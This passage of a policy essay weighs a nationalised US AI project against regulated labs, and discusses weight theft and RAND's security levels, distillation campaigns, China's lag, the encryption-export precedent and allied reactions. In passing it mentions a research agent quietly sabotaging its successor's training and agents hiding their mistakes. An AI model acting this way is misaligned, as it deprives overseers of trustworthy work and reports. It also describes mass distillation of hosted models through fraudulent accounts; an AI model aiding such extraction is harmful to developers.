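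Forethought says it is very unclear whether merging the labs would be good or bad, and tentatively guesses that it would be bad. It more confidently rejects the claim that rising training costs will force the labs to merge anyway. If advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and each still cover its training costs.

### What outsiders lose when the research is secret

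Much AI safety testing has taken place shortly before a model's public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with crash tests for cars, which make sense because most of the risk falls on the customer. But a research agent can do harm before it has any customers if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it quietly sabotages the training of its successor. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the governance of AI used inside the companies that develop it a critical blind spot.

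If the state project used its best models only internally, there would be no public launch to prompt testing. The project's own rules would determine who checked its AI agents and when.

Private companies already withhold a lot from outsiders, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report showed, but METR could still publish its estimate for critics to dispute. An evaluator of a classified project would need a clearance from the government that ran it, and could go to prison for telling the public about a serious warning that officials had ignored.

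Advocates could answer that outsiders with security clearances would see more than METR did. One precedent is JASON, a group of independent scientists that has advised the US government since 1960 on defense questions, many of them classified. A similar group might well find technical mistakes that the project's staff missed. It would be less useful against officials who wanted to hide something, because it would report to them.

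Secrecy would also slow safety research elsewhere. Forethought notes that competition gives companies a reason to publish safety work, because publishing makes them look responsible. If an American company publishes a method for catching agents that hide their mistakes, a French developer can use it. A state project could release such methods after review, but reviewers would have to judge whether each one revealed how American models work. They would probably be too cautious, since a leak would damage a reviewer's career more than an unnecessary delay would.

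Classification would also increase the danger of sabotage, because a rival that can't see what a project is doing may assume the worst. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily defended race would invite panic. Their warning conflicts with the strategy of keeping rivals unsure where to strike, since the secrecy that protects a data center could also convince China that it has little time left.

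### Whether a merged project would be faster

Merging the labs would combine their chips, but Forethought expects it to bring more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. Suppose, for illustration, that research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power. Three equal developers that merged would then work about 1.7 times as fast as each did alone. If security rules, relocation and extra management cut that speed by 40 percent, the merged project would be hardly faster than one of the original companies (1.73 × 0.6 ≈ 1.04). If they cut it by 20 percent, the project would be about 1.4 times as fast. Nobody knows the right numbers, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

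Competing companies also try different methods, so if one company chooses the wrong one, the others may not. In a merged project, one director's mistake could misdirect nearly all the country's best chips for a year.

The US lead over China might not grow even if American research sped up. Forethought thinks China could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off chip supplies. Politicians might also find a single state project harder to slow down. A president who had asked Congress for huge sums to beat China would have to explain why the project was pausing for six months. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that a merged project could use some of its lead to work on safety, though competing companies would also find it hard to pause.

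Strict security could also drive away the people the project needs. MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working in the United States, 38 percent had done their undergraduate degree in China, 37 percent in the United States, and about a quarter in other countries. The figures are four years old, use place of study as a stand-in for origin, and don't show how many researchers have since become American citizens. They still suggest that a project restricted to Americans by birth would lose most of the top researchers working in the country.

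Security clearances normally go only to US citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the top AI companies employ Chinese nationals. If the project excluded them, some would probably move to other countries, and some might take what they knew back to China.

Aschenbrenner would reply that only a few hundred core researchers need to work under the strictest rules. The Manhattan Project also made exceptions, including one for Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor and was legally an enemy alien for part of the war because he was still an Italian citizen. But the project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the bomb. A state AI project would face the same choice between losing good researchers and admitting a few spies.

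### Regulated companies, outside evaluators and agreements

Most of these critics still want the government to intervene in how the companies operate, although some want almost no intervention. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, says every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. That pattern is a good reason to distrust such calls, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

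Forethought describes a system of several regulated projects. A central body would have to approve any attempt to train a much more capable model, and the government would provide strong security or require it. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, the government could make the leader offer cheap access to models that are nearly its best. It could also make the leader sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its strongest model. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.)

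The last rule would spread weights on purpose, while the 2025 controls tried to limit their spread. Rules on foreign sales could still keep copies among American or allied companies, but each extra holder is another possible source of a leak. Forethought also describes a compromise in which a central project does the initial training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them.

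Public shareholding could be much weaker than Sanders proposes. Kalash favors small, non-voting stakes, with returns going into a public fund. According to a summary of his article, he worries about a government that is at once a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority. A separate fund with limited voting rights would keep officials from using the shares to control AI systems and make them less tempted to go easy on a company because its profits help the budget.

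Outside evaluators could examine some of what public release tests miss, as METR did at Anthropic, but METR was there by invitation. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill might hesitate to criticize it. A law could give evaluators access before a company starts using a new agent for its own research, and protect their right to publish a warning even if the company removes the technical details.

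The critics disagree more about agreements between states. MIRI wants governments to set the limit much earlier than automated research, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips in data centers. These are easier to monitor, but stopping there would delay many of AI's benefits. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and to cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so neither side faces a single moment when it must attack or lose. He would also spread AI infrastructure across many protected sites, which would be easier with several companies than with one secure compound.

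In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever happens, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Promises would be more convincing if breaking them triggered an automatic penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure that would lock or destroy themselves if their owner launched a first strike. The United States could evade this by training new AI without the mechanism. The proposed fix is to make discovery of such AI trigger the mechanism too, but that depends on someone finding it.

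An international project would give other governments a direct say. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop advanced AI together, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. An international project would still be a single project, but its director would answer to several governments. A president who wanted to use it for a coup would need to deceive or defeat the other governments.

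### Questions of fact and questions of trust

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Experts could learn more about how long sabotage would delay a large AI project, or how much faster research would go if the labs shared chips. The government could also test the staffing problem before merging any labs, by offering one developer a secure site and counting how many researchers were willing and able to work there. How likely humans are to lose control of AI is also a factual question, but evidence may not settle it before the government has to decide.

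The dispute over concentrated power is mostly about trust. Aschenbrenner trusts institutions that have restrained presidents for centuries, while Forethought doubts that they would still work against a government with AI far better than anyone else's. The June 2026 order to Anthropic doesn't resolve this. People who distrust companies can cite it as proof that officials can stop a dangerous model within hours, but the officials published no evidence for the order, which supports those who distrust them. Even Altman, whose company a state project would absorb, has said that it might be better if the government built AGI, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

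## Whether controls keep the capability in

How much these controls achieve depends on how much capability reaches others by routes they don't cover. Export licensing doesn't stop people who would never apply for a license, and customers who are refused a sale may be able to get the capability elsewhere. A state project would guard its secrets more closely, but foreign developers could still make the same discoveries.

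| Route | What can limit it | What does little about it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Security at the developer or at a government site | Export licenses and refusals to sell |
| Distillation from hosted models | Limits on who can use a model and how much it reveals | Licenses for weights, which never move |
| Rented foreign chips | Chip controls that cover remote users | Licenses for weights or hosted access |
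| People who change employers | Trade-secret law, deemed-export rules, secrecy within the company | Licenses for weights or chips |
| Published research | Developers' own restraint, or a new secrecy law | Existing export controls, which mostly exempt it |
| Independent development | Chip controls, which can slow it | Any control on American models |

### Stolen weights

Discussions of theft usually rely on a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from hacking to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop:

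- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: major criminal groups, and the developer's own employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by the world's leading intelligence agencies.
- SL5: operations that the most capable agencies treat as a top priority.

At SL2, a developer keeps the weights on a limited number of monitored servers, but its employees remain one of the biggest risks. At SL3, fewer people have access, and they work through software that resists copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which helps because a leading model's weights take up terabytes.

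SL4 should stop the kind of operation a leading agency can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 should stop the rare operation with its own specialists, research tailored to one target and immense resources. China would probably consider such an operation worthwhile to get the weights of a model that could automate AI research.

Developers don't publicly state which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety group. The available signs suggest they are below SL5 and probably below SL4. When Anthropic adopted stricter security in May 2025, it did not aim to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a detailed standard for the top level, came out only in 2026. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead researcher, Nevo, calls for a national effort to reach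 that level, which would be unnecessary if companies were already there. These signs are indirect, and a developer could have improved its security without announcing it.

RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks apparently came from outsiders the developer had given access to, which supports BIS's decision to ask who would receive each copy. A lack of confirmed thefts by foreign governments would not be very reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

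Export licensing does little to prevent theft. The diffusion rule set security conditions for copies sent abroad, and some of these conditions, such as dedicated storage devices and a program against insider threats, match measures in RAND's SL3. But they would not have protected the original in Virginia.

### Distillation from hosted models

Distillation is often legitimate. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics commonly distill companies' models for their research. The dispute in 2026 was about Chinese companies that allegedly distilled models secretly and against the developers' terms.

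In February, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. Chinese companies were using third-party services to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the requests concerned coding, the use of software tools and multistep tasks, all skills that a research agent needs.

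Later figures were much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May through July, about 1.6 million a day, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Better detection may explain part of the increase, but if the figures are right, the publicity in February didn't end the practice. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation too, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

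Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other businesses. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records and has a commercial interest in showing that cheaper competitors copied its work.

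The best independent support comes from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other records. Reuters found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. The documents suggest that the practice is widespread, though they don't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

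The US government has taken the developers' side. In an April memo, the White House accused groups, mainly Chinese, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" and planned to share information with American companies, according to PC Gamer. On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies and, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, listed the American models each had targeted. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

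Most of the reported replies came from the Chinese government. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusation when *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) covered the dispute in February. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", and the Commerce Ministry later called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound". The ministry's legal objection has some merit because distillation itself isn't illegal, although using fraudulent accounts may be. American developers themselves face accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

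Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in China, so the alleged campaigns got around an existing ban. A license requirement would add legal penalties, but it wouldn't make false names easier to spot.

Technical safeguards may do more. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, while its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. But distillation may not need much data. In its 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek reported that it greatly improved smaller models' reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. If Anthropic's safeguards had cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 99 percent, about 1.5 million would have remained, still more than DeepSeek used. The comparison is rough because some exchanges are far more useful than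 others. Companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop than direct collection.

The published figures don't show how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says that a significant part does, and that chip controls limit distillation because doing it on a large scale requires advanced chips. That may be right, but distillation also lets a developer achieve more with the chips it has, which weakens the controls.

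Outsiders can't distill a model that only its developer can use, so keeping the strongest research agents in-house should work better against distillation than restricting who may buy them.

### Rented chips

A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad can train its own model without using an American one. The November 2026 chip rule directly addresses these rentals, and an earlier rule applies a similar idea to data centers inside China. Since January, exporters seeking case-by-case review for H200 chips have had to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires the buyer to screen its users, and it caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The screening depends on the buyer's honesty, which American officials would probably find hard to check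 in China.

Chip controls are also a useful second line of defense. They can't prevent a leak, but stolen weights and leaked training methods have limited value without chips.

### What researchers know and publish

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels to them. A method can exist in code, documents and many employees' memories at once, and an important one may be short enough to explain in a phone call. Experts consulted for the paper thought that human routes, such as careless conversation, were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

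Better methods are also very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that obtained a year of improvements could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power. It could also use the methods in its next model, whereas stolen weights gradually become obsolete.

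An employee who joins a competitor takes a lot of this knowledge along without copying any files. California, where many leading developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid such moves. Trade-secret law still applies, but usually only after the damage is done. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit Chinese companies. He had copied the files in 2022 and 2023.

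Deemed-export licensing under ECCN 4E091 didn't restrict what foreign colleagues could learn about training, because the category covered only weights. BIS has gone further with chips, and since October 2022 has required American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced ones. A similar rule for AI research could stop an American from taking a job at a Beijing developer, but it wouldn't apply to a Chinese researcher who went home after being in California on a temporary visa.

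Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by letting each employee see only part of the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the main principle for protecting methods, but they expect the strictest versions to include limits on researchers' travel and communication. Those limits might slow domestic research as well as leaks to other countries.

Export controls generally don't apply to published research. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and developers around the world now use it in most language models. Leading companies could publish less, but a lot of research comes from elsewhere. In a Carnegie Endowment sample from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 41 percent of authors worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, according to EconoTimes. An American secrecy law would leave most of that work public.

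Published weights are hard to recall. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint.

### How far behind other developers are

If foreign developers can soon build an equally good model themselves, stopping every leak would gain little time. Estimates from 2026 of how far behind they are range from three to eight months.

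Epoch AI used its benchmark index to estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

The longest estimate of the lag comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. CAISI (2026) judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in software engineering, cyber, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together with a statistical method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions.

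On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high as V4's. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results make V4 look better. CAISI said they would put it roughly level with American models released only two months earlier. But DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

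The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. On three mathematics competitions, V4 scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, so those tests can barely distinguish them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models for public tests, even unintentionally, but not for tests they haven't seen. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. Its figure therefore seems more reliable than DeepSeek's, although CAISI belongs to the government of a rival country and outsiders can't inspect its private tests. PortBench also resembles a research agent's work more than a mathematics competition does, so the gap in automated research may be closer to eight months than to four.

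The estimated lag also depends on how it is counted. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind, based on a comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, released it in mid-June, about four months after Opus 4.6 came out. CAISI published its finding in July, which accounts for part of the difference.

A month after GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to the National Law Review. That suggests an even smaller gap in some kinds of coding. But one leaderboard is weak evidence about research in general, and Mythos 5 was not available to the public.

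Epoch AI and the UK institute compare open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares China with the United States. The results are similar because the best open models are mostly Chinese. But if Chinese developers keep stronger models private, China could be closer to the United States than its open models suggest.

American developers also keep models private, which probably makes the published figures for China's lag too low. Suppose an American developer uses its best model internally for four months before release, while a Chinese developer waits one month. If the Chinese developer's released models are eight months behind, its best internal model is about 11 months behind (8 + 4 − 1). These waiting times are invented, but METR found that Anthropic uses unreleased models to speed up its research, and tests of public models can't measure that advantage.

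### What a few months are worth

If the length of the tasks an AI system can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, a developer that is *g* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(g/4) times as long as its rival can. That factor is 2 for a four-month lead, about 2.8 for six months, 4 for eight months, and nearly 7 for the 11-month gap above.

With an eight-month lead, an American agent might complete a research task that takes a person 16 hours, while its Chinese counterpart could complete only a four-hour task. If the length of task each can do keeps doubling every four months, then eight months later the American agent can do a 64-hour task and the Chinese one a 16-hour task. The Chinese developer has reached its competitor's earlier level but still can't automate the longer projects that its competitor can. If the doubling time falls to two months, an eight-month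 lead means the American agent can do tasks 16 times as long.

Controls don't account for the whole American lead, because American developers also have more money and chips and would probably be ahead without any restrictions. If the lead is eight months with controls and would be five without them, controls have raised the advantage from a factor of about 2.4 to 4. Nobody has measured how much controls add to the lead, so claims that they have worked or failed usually rest on guesses.

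Even a three-month delay could be valuable if people use it to patch software or test the next model, though Aschenbrenner would consider an eight-month lead too short for safety work. A delay is much less useful against a danger that will be just as hard to deal with when the delay ends.

By the same reasoning, a thief gains only a limited advantage from stolen weights. If China is eight months behind, a stolen model saves it about eight months, and after that its own models would be as good. The gain is larger if, as Aschenbrenner fears, the stolen model speeds up Chinese research in the meantime.

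### The encryption precedent

The United States has already tried to keep an easily copied technology from spreading. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies generally needed a license to sell it abroad. They could more easily export weakened versions with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a researcher in France needed only eight days to break a message that the export version of Netscape's web browser had encrypted. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so trying them all would not have been feasible.

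The controls did not stop determined people from getting strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released his program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. His supporters later exported the source code legally by printing it in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. Foreign companies also wrote their own software. In 1999, researchers led by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

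American companies complained that they were losing sales to these products, and the government was losing in court, most notably in *Bernstein*. The government loosened the controls in stages. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

But the export controls did keep many foreign users on weak encryption for years, because most people use whatever comes with their software. A determined government or criminal could get PGP, while an ordinary customer of a foreign bank might have only 40-bit protection. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

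AI controls could fail in the same way, by keeping American models from ordinary foreign companies while China's leading developers use distillation or build their own. But a frontier model is much harder to reproduce than a strong encryption program, which one skilled programmer could write from published mathematics and run on a home computer. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and its weights are too large to print in a book.

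Encryption also stays useful without improving. A foreign company that obtained good 128-bit encryption in 1999 could have relied on it for decades, so the controls had little left to protect once it spread. Today's best AI model will be outdated within a year, so a foreign developer that obtains it will fall behind again unless it can build or steal the next one. Controls on AI can therefore preserve a lead even if they leak occasionally, while controls on encryption could not.

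Training methods and open models, like encryption, are very easy to copy. The experience with encryption controls in the 1990s is therefore a good reason to expect licenses for either to fail, but it is weaker evidence against controls on closed weights or chips.

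## How allies and China respond

American encryption controls opened a market for foreign companies, and critics of AI controls expect the same to happen with AI. They argue that if Washington can refuse a sale or cut off an account, other countries will build their own AI or get it from China. Foreign governments have talked about doing so, but there is much less evidence that American controls have caused them to do it.

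### From the 2025 list to Macron's warning

The diffusion rule's list of 18 allies included only 10 of the EU's 27 members, so a company based in Warsaw would have faced chip limits that one in Berlin did not. When the Biden administration announced the rule in January 2025, the European Commission objected to the restrictions on some member states and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. This complaint is weak evidence of what the excluded countries would have done, because Commerce abandoned the rule before anyone had to comply, and buyers in countries such as Poland never had to choose between waiting for Nvidia's chips and ordering Huawei's.

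The June 2026 order to Anthropic is better evidence, because it took away something foreigners were already using. Close allies lost access along with everyone else. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos 5, in sectors such as energy, water, health and telecommunications. The article names seven of the countries, and all but India were on the 2025 list.

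Five days after the order, G7 leaders had lunch in Evian with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products, according to the National Law Review.

French President Emmanuel Macron objected mostly to which countries the US shut out, not to controls themselves. In *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, he welcomes the American recognition that these models can be dangerous but calls the response "strictly nationalist". He wanted democracies to cooperate in keeping advanced AI from authoritarian governments. The diffusion rule would have given France much of this, since it let French companies receive controlled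 weights without a license application.

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi also worried about a sudden cutoff. Several delegations asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick about "trusted partner" status for countries or companies, but the summit ended without an agreement.

### What allies did next

Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. France's finance ministry started an initiative to persuade large corporate and public buyers in several European countries to choose European suppliers. The government said it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French competitor, ChapsVision, according to Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats*.

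The Palantir decision is the most concrete of these responses because an American company will lose a contract. But the economy minister did not expect the replacement until 2027, and officials had probably begun preparing the decision before the June order. Palantir's product is also easier to replace than Mythos 5, which had no European equivalent. The European Commission had likewise announced its plans for homegrown technology before the G7 met. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the order as another boost for that agenda, which seems right because Europe already had the policy.

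Much of the announced money is private, and investors may never spend all of it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that Macron's plans relied on a SoftBank proposal to invest up to €75 billion in data centers and on €93 billion in pledges from an investment summit. A Japanese-owned data center in France that runs on American chips would also give France less independence than the size of the investment suggests.

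The EU and German authorities paid about €500 million for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that opened in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, each about as fast as an H100. Under the assumptions used earlier for the diffusion rule's threshold, the whole machine would need about four months to perform 10^26 operations. But scientists in many fields share it, so no AI developer is likely to get all of it for that long.

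JUPITER also shows that independence is usually only partial. Washington can't switch off the processors already installed there, but it could require a license for their replacements. The National Law Review says that programs in the EU, the Gulf, India, Japan and South Korea have real funding, but that every credible one still depends on Nvidia hardware and mostly on American partners. By its figures, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. American organizations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, while no other country released more than eight.

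Many national models also start from another developer's weights. American models underlie more than a third of the sovereign projects that use an open base. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION use Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese government program helped pay for Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model when it came out in March 2026. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. South Korea has been stricter, and reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national program for using pretrained components that were not independent enough.

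These choices are poor evidence that controls drive countries to China. Japan was on the favored list, and Rakuten's model came out three months before the June order. A simpler explanation is that the leading American developers don't publish the weights of their best models, while several Chinese developers do. Repealing the American controls on weights didn't change that.

A downloaded Chinese base model offers some protection against a cutoff, unlike hosted access to an American model. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, Singapore could keep using its copy of Qwen and train it further, but it would have to find another source of improvements.

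Some countries respond to American controls by cooperating. Malaysia was one of the places where Chinese companies rented American chips. In November 2026, days before BIS published its rule on those rentals, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A country that wants more Nvidia chips may prefer reassuring Washington to looking for another supplier.

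### Chinese models on OpenRouter

The most quoted evidence of a shift to Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models processed about 61 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2026.

But the share was already that high on February 25, before the June order, according to *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026). Chinese open models had grown from 1.2 percent of use in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent during 2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. *One year of OpenRouter* (CodeSOTA, 2026) put the Chinese share at 52 percent in April 2026, up from 15 percent a year before.

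These figures show no clear jump after June, but they may be too imprecise to show one because the analysts count differently. For example, CodeSOTA includes only the nine largest vendors. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, writes that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction in March to more than half by July, which is hard to reconcile with 61 percent in February. The mid-2026 figure might be the February figure repeated. A proper test would compare weekly use by country before, during and after the shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks.

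OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, companies with their own contracts with Anthropic or Google, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. Leaving out downloaded models makes Chinese models look less popular than they are, while the other two omissions probably make them look more popular. American developers also use OpenRouter, and some of the Chinese models they use there run on American servers, so the Chinese share doesn't show how many foreign customers have left American suppliers.

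Token counts also measure volume rather than value. A program that writes code all night can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions. MiniMax's M2.5 model processed 2.45 trillion tokens in one week in February, nearly three times as many as before, mostly because of coding. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had only about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but about half of the spending. Anthropic's customers paid roughly seven times as much per token as everyone else did on average ((0.50 ÷ 0.12) ÷ (0.50 ÷ 0.88)). Many developers seem to buy cheap Chinese tokens for routine work and expensive American ones for hard problems.

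Chinese models are also popular by other measures, though these don't show why. The National Law Review reports that Qwen models have had more than a billion downloads and that about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, start from Qwen. One developer may download a model many times, but these counts at least include people who run the models themselves.

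Controls do seem to push countries toward alternatives politically, but there is only weak evidence that they change which models people use. Price and published weights explain most of the growth in the use of Chinese models at least as well as American controls do. This could still change, because a government that decided in June 2026 to stop relying on American AI would need years to build data centers and train staff, and its decision would hardly show in the usage figures yet.

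### China's draft catalogue

Countries that turn to Chinese models may find that Beijing can cut off access too. China has long kept a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. It added some algorithms in 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licenses for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

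A large model's core technology would need a license if the model met any one of these tests:

- training with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the American rule of 2025
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's top 10 for overall performance, specialized ability, amount of use, safety, training efficiency or similar measures.

The first test currently covers no models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The second test covers four recent models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

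The two tests give such different results because many Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name suggests that about 95 billion are active. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. A test based on total parameters can therefore cover models from developers who are short of chips, though they could avoid it by making their models slightly smaller. The top-10 test is harder to avoid, but the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

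Unlike ECCN 4E091, the draft covers not only weights but also source code, architecture designs, and methods for training models and running them faster. It also covers agents, which it defines by abilities such as planning, using tools and coordinating with other agents. An agent good enough at AI research might well meet that definition, though the draft doesn't single out AI research.

China's draft export controls would still let foreigners use restricted models through apps, websites and online services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports of open-source AI could get automatic licenses. Putting a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company using its own foreign servers might also get an automatic license.

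A Brazilian AI company that wants help from China with its research can download GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August, or open an account with a Chinese service. Under the draft, a Chinese seller would need a license only to provide the company with something unpublished, such as the training code behind a restricted model. These rules would do more to protect how Chinese developers build models than to keep foreigners from using those models for research.

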